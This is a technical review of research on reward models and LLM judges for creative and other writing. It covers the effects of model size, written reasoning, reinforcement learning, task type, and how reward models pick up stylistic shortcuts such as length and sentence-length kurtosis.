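A specialised reward model usually differs from a large judge in both training and size, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of size. A better test is to train models of several sizes on the same preference pairs. Four groups have done this with pairs about writing, and others with general preference data. Some also compared models that write out their reasoning with models that give only a verdict, and the results of those comparisons seem to contradict each other.

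### LitBench from 1 to 8 billion parameters

Fein and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on LitBench's pairs. The effect of size depended on the type of model.

| Type of model | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|
| Generative, verdict only | no significant improvement |
| Generative, with reasoning copied from GPT-4.1 | steady improvement, up to 74 per cent |
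| Bradley-Terry | depends on the base model, especially at 3 billion parameters or fewer |
| LLM judge, untrained | clear improvement |

The group suggests that a generative model with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters could do about as well as one with 7 or 8 billion. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller model would need about an eighth to a fifth as much.

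Untrained judges probably gain from size because they have to infer what Reddit's readers like. Training supplies that information directly, so extra parameters add less.

But noise in the votes could also produce a flat curve, by limiting how high even a better model can score. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 LitBench pairs, and it matched the votes on 79 per cent of 1,000 held-out pairs. That is only one point above the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, although the 32-billion-parameter model had half as many training pairs and a different test set. Some of its test stories may also have appeared in its training pairs, because many LitBench stories belong to more than one pair.

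### WQRM with 0.4 and 70 billion parameters

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared models that differed much more in size. WQRM uses ModernBERT-Large, an encoder (a model that reads text but doesn't write it) with about 0.4 billion parameters. The group also trained seven versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same 1,000 LAMP pairs. Some versions learned to pick the better of two paragraphs, one learned to score a single paragraph, and others learned both.

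For four of the Llama versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote reasons for the labels, using examples by two professional writers as a guide. During training, the group put these reasons either in the prompt or in the answer Llama had to produce. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model got right.

| Model and training | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Average |
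|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, both tasks | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama, picking, reasons in prompt | 100.0 | 80.5 | 74.9 | 43.0 | 52.8 | 70.2 |
| Llama, both tasks, reasons in prompt | 99.6 | 69.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama, both tasks, reasons in answer | 99.1 | 76.3 | 71.7 | 42.6 | 55.2 | 68.9 |
| Llama, picking, reasons in answer | 99.9 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 67.3 |
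| Llama, both tasks | 94.8 | 52.0 | 71.3 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 60.6 |
| Llama, picking | 88.1 | 45.1 | 71.7 | 35.6 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Llama, scoring | 44.8 | 50.0 | 40.3 | 50.0 | 54.3 | 47.9 |

The encoder's 4-point lead over the best Llama version comes entirely from Style Mimic, where it is 24 points ahead. On the other four datasets, the two models are within 2.5 points of each other, and Llama's average would be a point higher than the encoder's without Style Mimic. Five of the seven Llama versions preferred the student's imitation to the award-winning author's original in most Style Mimic pairs.

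The gap is wider when both models have the same training data and no written reasons. The encoder then averages 74.3 and Llama 60.6. On LAMP, which most resembles the training data, they are only about a point apart. The large model learned the editors' preferences about as well as the small one but applied them less successfully to other texts.

Chakrabarty's group trained the two models differently, so the encoder's win doesn't show that small models are better judges. They updated all the encoder's weights, but for Llama they used QLoRA, which saves memory by keeping the original weights fixed in compressed form and training a small set of additional ones. The encoder learned to produce a score directly, while Llama learned to write the score as text. Llama could write only whole numbers from 1 to 10, which makes ties likely, and the test settled ties at random. The group suggest that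 the tuning method or the training loss could explain the encoder's win.

### Copied reasoning on LitBench

When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model to write explanations like GPT-4.1's before its verdict, its accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 78 per cent without the explanations.

Judges were 14.8 per cent more accurate when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations had little relation to accuracy. The explanations may therefore have been mostly plausible commentary that had little to do with which story readers preferred.

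GPT-4.1 was 8 points less accurate as a judge on LitBench than the models trained on the labels alone, so a model trained to copy its explanations could learn GPT-4.1's taste instead of Reddit's. The model would also mostly be trained to predict the wording of the explanation rather than the verdict. If an explanation has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, the explanation makes up more than 99 per cent of the tokens that the model learns to predict.

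### Reinforcement learning in the October 2026 study

Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning can help when a model learns it by trial and error. They used their 32-billion-parameter model to relabel about 22,000 other LitBench pairs, then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the new labels. The judges' accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with the 32-billion-parameter model, not with readers.

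The group tried several ways of teaching the 4-billion-parameter judge to reason:

| Training | Agreement with the 32-billion model (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| Its own reasoning, kept when the verdict was right | 60.7 |
| Reasoning copied from Qwen3-32B | 64.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 83.2 |

In GRPO, the judge writes eight reasoned verdicts for the same comparison. Each correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. Training then makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage:

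advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

If six of the eight verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right verdict gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning resembles another model's. GRPO also makes reasoning that led to a wrong verdict less likely, whereas training on the judge's own successful reasoning only reinforces what it already does.

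Accuracy rose from 59.7 per cent to 68.7 after 150 steps, 71.5 after 200, 79.2 after 250 and 82.3 after 300. If the group had stopped at 150 steps, reinforcement learning would have looked only 4 points better than copying.

At all five sizes, the reasoning judges agreed with the 32-billion-parameter model more often than judges that gave only a verdict, although the verdict-only judges were usually better for training a writing model. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning (GRPO), while the verdict-only judges learned by imitating the labels, so part of the reasoning judges' higher agreement could come from reinforcement learning rather than from written reasoning.

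An agreement rate of 83.2 per cent also doesn't mean that the small judge predicts votes better than LitBench's 78 per cent models. The 32-billion model matches the votes 79 per cent of the time. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the small judge would match the votes with probability

0.79 × 0.832 + 0.21 × 0.168 = 0.69

The second term counts pairs on which the small judge disagrees with the large one and is right. If the small judge disagrees only on pairs where the large one does no better than chance, both models would match the votes 79 per cent of the time. The small judge's real accuracy on votes is probably between these figures.

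### How far the training method explains the conflict

Results from training models to copy written reasoning mostly agree. This training hurt performance on LitBench, and in the later study it gained less than 5 points over no training. In that study, reinforcement learning scored 18.5 points higher than copying, with the same base model and labels. The training method therefore matters a great deal, and LitBench's result is evidence against copying GPT-4.1's reasoning rather than against reasoning in general.

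Copied reasons did help the 70-billion-parameter Llama models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained. Requiring the models to write the reasons raised their average by 8 to 10 points, depending on the tasks they had learned. But the models started at only 58 to 61 per cent, and more than half of the gain came from Art or Artifice, the smallest of the five datasets. Copied reasoning may help a model that has learned little from the labels and harm one that has learned a lot.

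*Rewarding Creativity* combined the two methods. The researchers started with more than 4,000 story pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair in both orders, and they kept its reasoning only when both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs passed this test, at most 35 per cent of the total, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random verdicts. A strong model's reasoning was evidently a poor guide to these experts' preferences. The researchers used the remaining pairs for reinforcement learning, along with extra pairs on which several language models agreed.

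The resulting models did better than a Bradley-Terry model on 500 test pairs labelled by screenwriters. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, scored 64.5 per cent, compared with 54.1 per cent for the Bradley-Terry model. This is the best evidence that trained reasoning can help predict people's judgments of stories, though the extra pairs may account for some of the gap.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough. In the EnGRICH experiments, GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's agreement with LitBench's votes by only half a point, while Raychev's judge gained more than 20 points after training on at most 4,800 comparisons. The small share of story pairs in EnGRICH's training mixture may explain part of the difference. Votes are also harder to learn than another model's verdicts, which follow a consistent rule.

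In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a reasoning judge for Chinese writing scored 57.5 per cent on cultural and creative texts, while the same team's scalar reward model scored 64.7 per cent. The scalar model was trained on much more data, and the reasoning judge's accuracy had not clearly levelled off.

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* that reinforcement learning can make a model stop reasoning. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix, such as judging whether a reply meets guidelines on sensitivity, using labels from human annotators. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, improved Mistral on all four tasks but made Qwen2.5 worse on three.

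On one of those three tasks, Qwen's score fell from 0.805 to 0.749, where 1 is perfect, and its responses shrank from about 300 tokens to 170. Its final score was almost the same as the 0.748 it scored without reasoning before training. The researchers think this happened because guessing the label earned as much reward as deliberating.

Simply rewarding length didn't help, because Qwen then filled its answers with repetitive nonsense. Adding a bonus for length only when the verdict was correct, and only below a limit, raised the score to 0.851. The tasks aren't about literary quality, but the results show that rewarding correct verdicts doesn't guarantee useful reasoning.

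The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of judgment. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reviewed individual cases and found that reasoning helped judges when they had to check something, as in mathematics and code, and could hurt when it brought in irrelevant considerations. Choosing between two competent stories involves little checking and many considerations that could distract a judge.

None of these experiments uses reinforcement learning to train two otherwise identical judges on readers' votes about stories, one with reasoning and one without. Such an experiment would show whether reasoning improves on the 78 per cent that models reach without it.

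### The cost of training and running the models

Fein and colleagues estimate that their whole project used 500 GPU-hours on Nvidia A40 cards, including failed runs, the experiments with looser filters and some of the judging. That is less than three days on their eight-card machine.

The 8-billion-parameter models took up to a day each to train. If every run used all eight cards, a full day would take 192 GPU-hours, and the total of 500 GPU-hours would cover fewer than three such runs. That is hard to reconcile with the group training two model families in three ways, though some runs may have used fewer cards or finished sooner.

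Reinforcement learning needs more computation per example because the judge writes out its reasoning many times for each one. Raychev and colleagues report 300 steps, each with 16 comparisons and eight responses per comparison, for a total of 38,400 written judgments. A verdict-only model can learn from a similar number of examples by predicting one short answer for each.

Reasoning also makes a judge slower, but the extra computation can be modest. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which had not been trained as judges, on RewardBench, a general benchmark. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points for less than twice the computation. Two LitBench stories total about 1,500 tokens, so writing 600 tokens of reasoning would increase the tokens the model processes by about 40 per cent. The delay would grow by more than that,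 because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time.

### What a larger model adds

The cleanest comparisons of size come from general preference data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same three sets of preference pairs. The table shows how often each model agreed with public votes on chatbot answers, and how often it picked the correct answer to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. The scores are percentages, corrected for length and formatting.

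| Training pairs | Votes, 7B | Votes, 72B | Knowledge, 7B | Knowledge, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 70.2 |
| About 100,000 | 63.2 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 72.4 |
| About 800,000 | 66.2 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 79.0 |

Increasing model size tenfold added 7 to 11 points on knowledge but only about 2 on votes, the same gain as from the smaller Athene model to the larger one. The small model trained on 800,000 pairs also matched more votes than the large model trained on 100,000, although the datasets differ in more than size.

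Data mattered more than size in earlier work too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough formula for reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training pairs:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

By this formula, making the model about 4.4 times as large would give the same gain as doubling the data. The formula may not apply to stories, since the same researchers saw quite different behaviour on another preference dataset.

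Size could still help in ways that average accuracy does not show. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, and the smaller models gave more weight to style than to overall quality. Wang and colleagues likewise found that larger models relied less on length and formatting. If the test labels favour a certain style, ignoring style will not raise a model's measured accuracy.

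There is little evidence that larger models judge writing better. The 32-billion-parameter model in *Rewarding Creativity* scored 68.3 per cent, about 4 points more than the 7-billion one, but with 500 test pairs that gap could be chance. On WritingPreferenceBench, doubling the size of one RM-R1 model raised its score by 6 points in English and 12 in Chinese. LitBench's verdict-only models did not measurably improve with size. In most of these comparisons, using a larger model with the same training data seems to add a few points at most, much less than the 20 points that Llama 3.1 8B gained from training on LitBench.

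The largest model trained on LitBench pairs has 32 billion parameters, and the largest reward model trained on LAMP has 70 billion. Both are much smaller than the largest models available. No experiment found so far trains both a small model and a frontier-size one to judge on the same pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on LAMP, but to edit paragraphs, not to judge them. Training it to judge as well would have shown how much of WQRM's lead over GPT-4o came from the training data.

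## Evidence from greetings, role-play, humour and essays

Outside stories and literary prose, the results for small trained models are mixed. They beat large prompted models at judging role-play and marking school essays, but lost to them at picking the funnier cartoon caption. When researchers used each kind of judge to train a model to write Chinese greetings, the two worked about equally well.

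### Chinese greetings

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared two sources of reward for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write messages for occasions such as Chinese New Year or the purchase of a new car.

The first was a Bradley-Terry reward model built from 7,896 preference pairs, a fifth of which were held back for testing. Language models labelled the pairs. One argued for a greeting, another argued against it, a third weighed the two arguments and a fourth checked the third's decision.

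The second was an LLM judge that used written principles to score good greetings 1 and bad ones 0. To improve its prompt, the group had another model write bad greetings that were hard to tell from good ones. When the judge misclassified a greeting, a third model diagnosed the mistake and suggested a correction.

Trained evaluators then scored the finished writers' greetings from 1 to 3 on five qualities, including language and creativity. A greeting passed if its weighted average was at least 2. The table gives the percentage that passed.

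| Writer | Common requests | Less common requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| Reward model only | training did not converge | training did not converge |
| LLM judge only | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| Fine-tuned, then reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Fine-tuned, then LLM judge | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 93.0 | 85.6 |

Wei's group conclude that the judge produces better writing, but its best results beat the reward model's by only 0.4 and 1.2 points. Every printed percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 greetings per score. With that many greetings, the gaps have standard errors of about 1.4 and 1.7 points, so the two methods are tied. When both methods start from the fine-tuned writer, the reward model is ahead by 1.6 and 1.0 points, which could also be chance. The low pass mark may also hide differences,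 since an acceptable greeting counts as much as an excellent one.

The judge's clearer advantage is practical. It could train the original Qwen model directly, while the reward model worked only after fine-tuning.

The group also tested both judging methods on 2,000 greetings, half popular with users and half unpopular. The team of four models classified 87.6 per cent correctly and the single judge 85.5 per cent. The judge accepted about 27 per cent of the unpopular greetings, and the team 13 per cent. The team agreed with human evaluators 80 to 87 per cent of the time, and the judge more than 70 per cent. These figures don't measure the reward model, which was trained on the team's verdicts. Because language models supplied both rewards, the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model trained on human labels would have beaten the judge.

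### Role-play

In role-play, a chatbot speaks as a given character, and a judge decides which of two replies better suits the character and conversation. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, trained RoleRM, an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, for this task. Annotators ranked five replies at a time in about 35,000 conversations, which gave roughly 205,000 pairs after filtering. The group added 50,000 samples from public role-play datasets and about 106,000 general preference pairs.

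| Model | Type | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoleRM (8B) | specialised reward model | 88.3 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | general reward model | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 67.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 65.2 |
| CharacterRM | older specialised reward model | 61.1 |

The benchmark appears to have about 430 pairs, judging by the steps between the printed percentages. With that many pairs, RoleRM's 19-point lead over GPT-4o is about seven standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

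But the test and training data draw on the same four public datasets, although Ding's group kept the individual examples separate. The better replies in the test are dialogue from novels, films and television that DeepSeek-V3.1 reworded to match the style of machine-written replies. If the group built its extra training pairs in the same way, RoleRM may have partly learned to recognise where a reply came from.

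The test also consists mostly of clear cases. Of 1,000 candidate pairs, 172 passed the automatic and human filters. Rewording the human lines cut disagreement among annotators from 14.2 to 2.8 per cent, so noisy labels can't explain why GPT-5 got about a third of the pairs wrong.

CharacterRM was trained on role-play but scored lower than all three judges in the table, which shows that such training is not enough by itself. It came from an earlier project built around a Chinese benchmark.

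Ding's group also tested how to turn a ranking of five replies into pairs. Comparing only neighbours gives four pairs, comparing every reply with the best and worst gives seven, and using every combination gives ten. Training on neighbours alone did not converge reliably, probably because those replies differ least. With the other two methods, removing uncertain pairs made training more stable and raised accuracy. Accuracy improved again after several experts rechecked the best and worst replies in the uncertain groups.

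### Cartoon captions

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers submit thousands of suggestions. Other readers rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. The rankings provide preference pairs for humour.

In *On the Wings of Imagination*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several models as automatic judges of captions, using pairs from 200 contests. Training on ranked captions raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score from 53.5 to 60.0 per cent. Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored 68.5 and GPT-5 scored 73.5. The order was the same on a second set of captions, where the trained Llama scored 58.0 and GPT-5 scored 70.0. With about 200 pairs in each test, GPT-5's leads over the trained Llama are two and a half to three standard errors.

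This is the clearest loss for a small trained model in the tasks covered here. A larger model did learn the readers' preferences, so they are not too erratic to learn. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 caption pairs from 279 contests and tested it on 100 others. GPT-4o received descriptions of the cartoons and explanations of the jokes written by another model, o1-preview.

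The easier test pairs contain a caption ranked in the top 10 and one ranked around 1,000th. The harder pairs contain a caption ranked 30th to 39th and one ranked 300th to 309th. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Human experts, average | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Best human expert | 85.3 | 68.0 |

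The best expert was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest. The five experts saw the actual cartoons and judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so the comparison with them is rough.

Fine-tuning helped much more than describing the audience. Zhou's group wrote nine prompts asking the judge to answer as a particular person, such as a lawyer or Mankoff. The best prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5 to 76.5 per cent on a sample of 200 pairs.

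The 76.5 figure is hard to reconcile with the 67.3 in the main results, which also used the best persona, example pairs and explanations. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 9-point gap. Fine-tuning gained about 6 points over prompted GPT-4o if 76.5 is the more representative figure, or about 15 if 67.3 is.

*HumorRank* (2026) reports that no LLM judge it tested was reliable on humour by default. Judges tended to give the same few scores when rating jokes one at a time, and to favour jokes from their own model family when comparing pairs.

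### School essays

Essay marking is less open-ended, because human markers follow a rubric. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, used 12,978 essays by American school students on eight assignments. They measured agreement with the markers by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores for the same essay) / (average squared gap when the scores are paired at random)

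As with ordinary kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Model | Training | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | reinforcement learning on scores and feedback | 0.803 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | imitation of markers' scores | 0.784 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | none, best prompt | 0.506 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | none, best prompt | 0.471 |

The trained model's lead is large, and these prompted models are from 2026. But a judge that uses the scale differently from the markers gets a lower QWK, even if it ranks the essays well. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the markers' and the same average and spread, its QWK is 0.8. If it then marks every essay one standard deviation lower, its QWK falls to 0.53.

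Both prompted models marked essays too low. The best prompt asked them to explain why an essay did not deserve the next score down, and it raised Qwen3.7-Max's result from 0.446 to 0.506. Much of the remaining gap could come from the scoring scale. Asking each model to pick the better of two essays would show how much.

Model size made little difference without fine-tuning. In earlier results that Jin's group collected, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.452 when prompted, about the same as much larger models with an ordinary prompt. Fine-tuning raised its score to 0.789. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites a similar result on TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on a dataset of 480 essays, reached 0.78 and beat GPT-4.

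Two of the eight assignments ask for an argument. On these, the trained model scored 0.839 and 0.734, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 0.275 and 0.525 with its best prompt. These results are the closest evidence here on argument quality, but the marks measure how well a student met a rubric, not whether the essay persuaded readers.

The trained model was less impressive at explaining its marks. When Jin's group rewarded only correct scores, QWK reached 0.802 but the written feedback got worse, and evaluators preferred the untrained model's feedback in 89 per cent of 240 comparisons. After the group added a reward for good feedback on about 5 per cent of training steps, evaluators preferred the trained model's feedback 65 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model, still scored 0.798 on the group's automatic measure of feedback, against 0.679 for the trained model.

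Written criteria can also substantially improve a prompted judge's results on that measure. GPT-5.5 matched evaluators' choices between two pieces of feedback 78.7 per cent of the time when it compared the pieces directly, and 91.9 per cent of the time when it checked each one against a detailed list of yes-or-no questions. But criteria barely helped on the creative writing pairs in LongJudgeBench.

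### Answers based on documents

Judging whether a chatbot's answer is faithful to the documents it was given is a less subjective task. *RAGferee*, by Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, trained Bradley-Terry models with 7 to 24 billion parameters for this task on 4,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 classified the candidate answers. The chosen answer had to address the question and be supported by the documents, while the rejected one failed at least one of these tests. In a tenth of the pairs, the documents did not contain the answer and the chosen response said so.

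The test was ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs from another group.

| Model | Parameters | Training pairs | Score (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGferee, Mistral version | 24B | 4,000 | 75.2 | 50 |
| RAGferee, Qwen version | 7B | 4,000 | 70.0 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward | 27B | 80,000 | 59.7 | 50 |
| o1 | not published | none for judging | 55.3 | 25 |
| SFRJudge | 70B | 680,000 | 51.4 | 25 |

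Coman and colleagues report that their models beat general ones with more than 70 billion parameters, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Models that compare two answers had to choose correctly in both orders, which a random guesser does only 25 per cent of the time, while models that score each answer separately had to be right only once. If the benchmark averaged accuracy over the two orders instead, SFRJudge would score between 51.4 and 75.7, and o1 between 55.3 and 77.7. The best RAGferee model might not beat o1 if both were scored the same way.

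The comparison behind the 15.5-point lead over Skywork-Reward is fair. Nearly three-quarters of the lead comes from two of the benchmark's eight parts. When the documents lacked an answer, the 24-billion-parameter RAGferee model preferred the refusal 81.6 per cent of the time and Skywork-Reward 23.2 per cent. When one answer was needlessly long, RAGferee preferred the concise one 76.5 per cent of the time and Skywork-Reward 43.5 per cent. General preference training seems to teach that any answer beats a refusal and that more detail is better, and 4,000 training pairs were enough to teach RAGferee the opposite.

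Skywork-Reward was better at recognising the more complete summary, scoring 69.7 per cent against 65.3. The advantage also disappeared when Coman's group removed the documents from the training examples, and scores fell to between 52 and 57 per cent.

### Which tasks suit a small trained model

| Task | Small trained model's result | Labels | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings | tied with an LLM judge as a training signal | language models | similar requests |
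| Role-play | 19 points ahead of GPT-4o | annotators, with uncertain pairs removed | same source datasets |
| Captions | 8.5 to 13.5 points behind GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | pooled readers' ratings | same contest |
| Essays | QWK of 0.80 against 0.51 | markers using a rubric | same assignments |
| Answers from documents | 15.5 points ahead of the best general reward model | a language model | different dataset |

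A narrow task doesn't guarantee a win. Captions for one magazine's contest are about as narrow as writing gets, and the small model lost.

The role-play experiments suggest that clear labels help, and so do the caption results, where fine-tuning improved GPT-4o by 15 points on the easier pairs and 9 on the harder ones. But the caption rankings were clear enough for GPT-4o to learn from, so unclear labels don't explain why the small model lost.

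Similarity between training and test data matters too. RAGferee's training pairs all came from question answering. Its 24-billion-parameter model beat Skywork-Reward by an average of 15 points on the faithfulness, completeness and conciseness of answers, but by only 6 on the same qualities in summaries. Role-play and essays had closely matched training and test data, but so did captions.

How well the large judge already predicts the labels may matter as much. Ye and colleagues trained models for text creation, mathematics and code, which beat GPT-4o by 17, 10 and 2 points respectively. The lead was smaller in code than in text creation mostly because GPT-4o was 12.5 points more accurate on code, while the trained model was 2.3 points less accurate. The text dataset was also more than twice as large as either of the others, which may have helped the text-creation model.

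Captions may be different because a joke often depends on knowledge that isn't in the text, such as a cultural reference or a double meaning. Larger models have more of that knowledge, and a small model can't learn it from a few thousand pairs. But Shang's group trained its small model only as one candidate judge, so better training might narrow the gap. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 5,580 pairs and explanations that Zhou's group gave GPT-4o would test this directly.

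## How reward models learn the style of their training pairs

A reward model learns whatever distinguishes the chosen texts from the rejected ones, and a surface difference is often the easiest to learn. High accuracy on familiar kinds of text, as in role-play and essay marking, can therefore come from either good judgement or a stylistic shortcut.

### Why a shortcut stops further learning

Suppose a text's score has two parts:

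score = a × surface feature + b × plot quality

The surface feature could be anything easy to detect from the wording, such as how rarely a text uses a phrase that language models often produce. In each of 100 training pairs, the chosen text scores one unit higher on this feature. Its plot is one unit better in 70 pairs and one unit worse in 30. Both weights, a and b, start at zero.

In a Bradley-Terry model, each pair pushes the weights in proportion to 1 − P, the probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome. At the start, P is 0.5 for every pair. The average push on the surface weight is 0.5, but the push on the plot weight is only 0.2, because 30 of the pairs push it the wrong way. Training in small steps then gives these values:

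| Stage | Surface weight a | Plot weight b | Loss | Push on a | Push on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Early | 1.45 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Late | 4.97 | 0.43 | 0.006 | 0.006 | below 0.0001 |

By the late stage the model is almost certain about every pair, so 1 − P is close to zero and the weights barely change. The plot weight has stopped at about half the 0.85 it would have reached if the surface feature had been equal in both texts. The surface weight is more than 11 times as large as the plot weight.

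This leads the model to choose badly on new pairs. If one story's plot is a full unit better and the other story has a tenth of a unit more of the surface feature, the model picks the second story (0.50 against 0.43). A very low training loss is therefore a warning sign when the labels are supposed to reflect taste. Without the surface feature, the loss in this example could not fall below 0.61, because the plot predicts only 70 per cent of the labels.

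A surface feature that predicts the label only some of the time does less damage. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer is chosen in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs in open preference datasets. Suppose the figure is 60 per cent and length is unrelated to plot. The loss then never gets near zero, and the plot weight reaches its full 0.85. But the length weight settles at 0.41, so a shorter story with a better plot wins by only 0.44 instead of 0.85. The model has learned about plot but also has a permanent bias towards length. LitBench's length pruning removes this kind of shortcut, and the small judges that preferred polished wrong answers on LLMBar had probably learned a similar one.

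### StoryReward's first version

Xia and colleagues trained the first version of StoryReward on pairs in which the chosen text was a human story and the rejected text was a language model's. The model picked the best of four stories in StoryRMB less than 30 per cent of the time, barely better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

The group attributes this to surface differences between human and machine stories so large that the model could rely on superficial features of the language without using the quality of the story. They also saw training converge quickly, as we would expect from the example when one feature separates every pair.

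But the model can't simply have learned to recognise human writing. A human story is the right answer in 509 of StoryRMB's 1,133 items, so a model that always picked it would have scored at least 45 per cent. This model scored below 30 per cent, so it got at most 339 items right. If it was guessing on the other 624 items, it picked the human story in no more than 36 per cent of the 509.

The reward model may have learned narrow cues, such as the habits of the particular models that wrote its rejected stories, or features of text from the websites that supplied the human ones. Those cues could easily be missing from the StoryRMB benchmark. For the items with a human story, the competing models were prompted to write like a thoughtful novelist, vary their sentence lengths and avoid mechanical repetition, which may have weakened some of the usual signs of machine prose.

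Xia's group present their explanation as a possibility. They could test it further by running the failed model on pairs from its training sources that it was not trained on. Near-perfect accuracy would show that the model had found a shortcut, while low accuracy would point to some other fault in the training.

The fix was to use pairs produced by human-guided continuation. Language models write both texts in each pair, so the reward model can no longer lower its loss by distinguishing human wording from machine wording.

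It's hard to say how much this fix helped by itself, because the final StoryReward was also trained on three other kinds of pairs. Replacing the continuation pairs lowered its published average by only 2.2 points, from 75.0 to 72.8. A reward model can still do better on the rewriting pairs by detecting which passages a machine wrote, though the contrast is weaker than in the failed version.

### Sentence lengths in the final model

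Xia and colleagues looked for a remaining stylistic bias by measuring the sentences in the stories that each reward model picked. *Can Humans Detect AI?* describes the relevant difference: *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) lists variation in sentence length among its measures because people mix short and long sentences more often than language models do. Xia's group used a related measure, kurtosis:

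kurtosis = average of (length − mean length)⁴ / (standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. Higher values mean that a few sentences are far shorter or longer than the rest. Sentence lengths can vary a lot and still have a low kurtosis. A passage that alternates between 5-word and 25-word sentences has a standard deviation of 10 words and a kurtosis of −2, while a passage with nine 15-word sentences and one 45-word sentence has a standard deviation of 9 words and a kurtosis of 5.1.

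| Stories picked by | Kurtosis | Difference from labelled winners |
|---|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen | 1.006 | +11.8% |
| GRM (8B, general reward model) | 0.957 | +6.4% |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 0.922 | +2.4% |
| QRM (8B, general reward model) | 0.906 | +0.6% |
| Labelled winners | 0.900 | |
| Skywork-Reward (27B) | 0.760 | −15.6% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 0.688 | −23.6% |

StoryReward-Qwen picked stories with more uneven sentences than the labelled winners. The group suggest that the model may use unevenness as a stand-in for quality because its training data contains human stories.

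StoryReward-Qwen's mistakes give stronger evidence than the average does. When it picked the right story, the kurtosis averaged 0.996, compared with 0.900 for all winners, so the winners it missed must have averaged less. If it was right 75 per cent of the time, they averaged about 0.61, and the stories it wrongly preferred averaged 1.015. So it tended to miss winners with even sentences and pick uneven stories instead.

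The exact size of that gap is uncertain because the published averages are inconsistent. Given the averages for right and wrong picks, the overall average of 1.006 would imply an accuracy of about 45 per cent instead of 75. At 45 per cent, the missed winners would average about 0.82, still well below the stories picked in their place.

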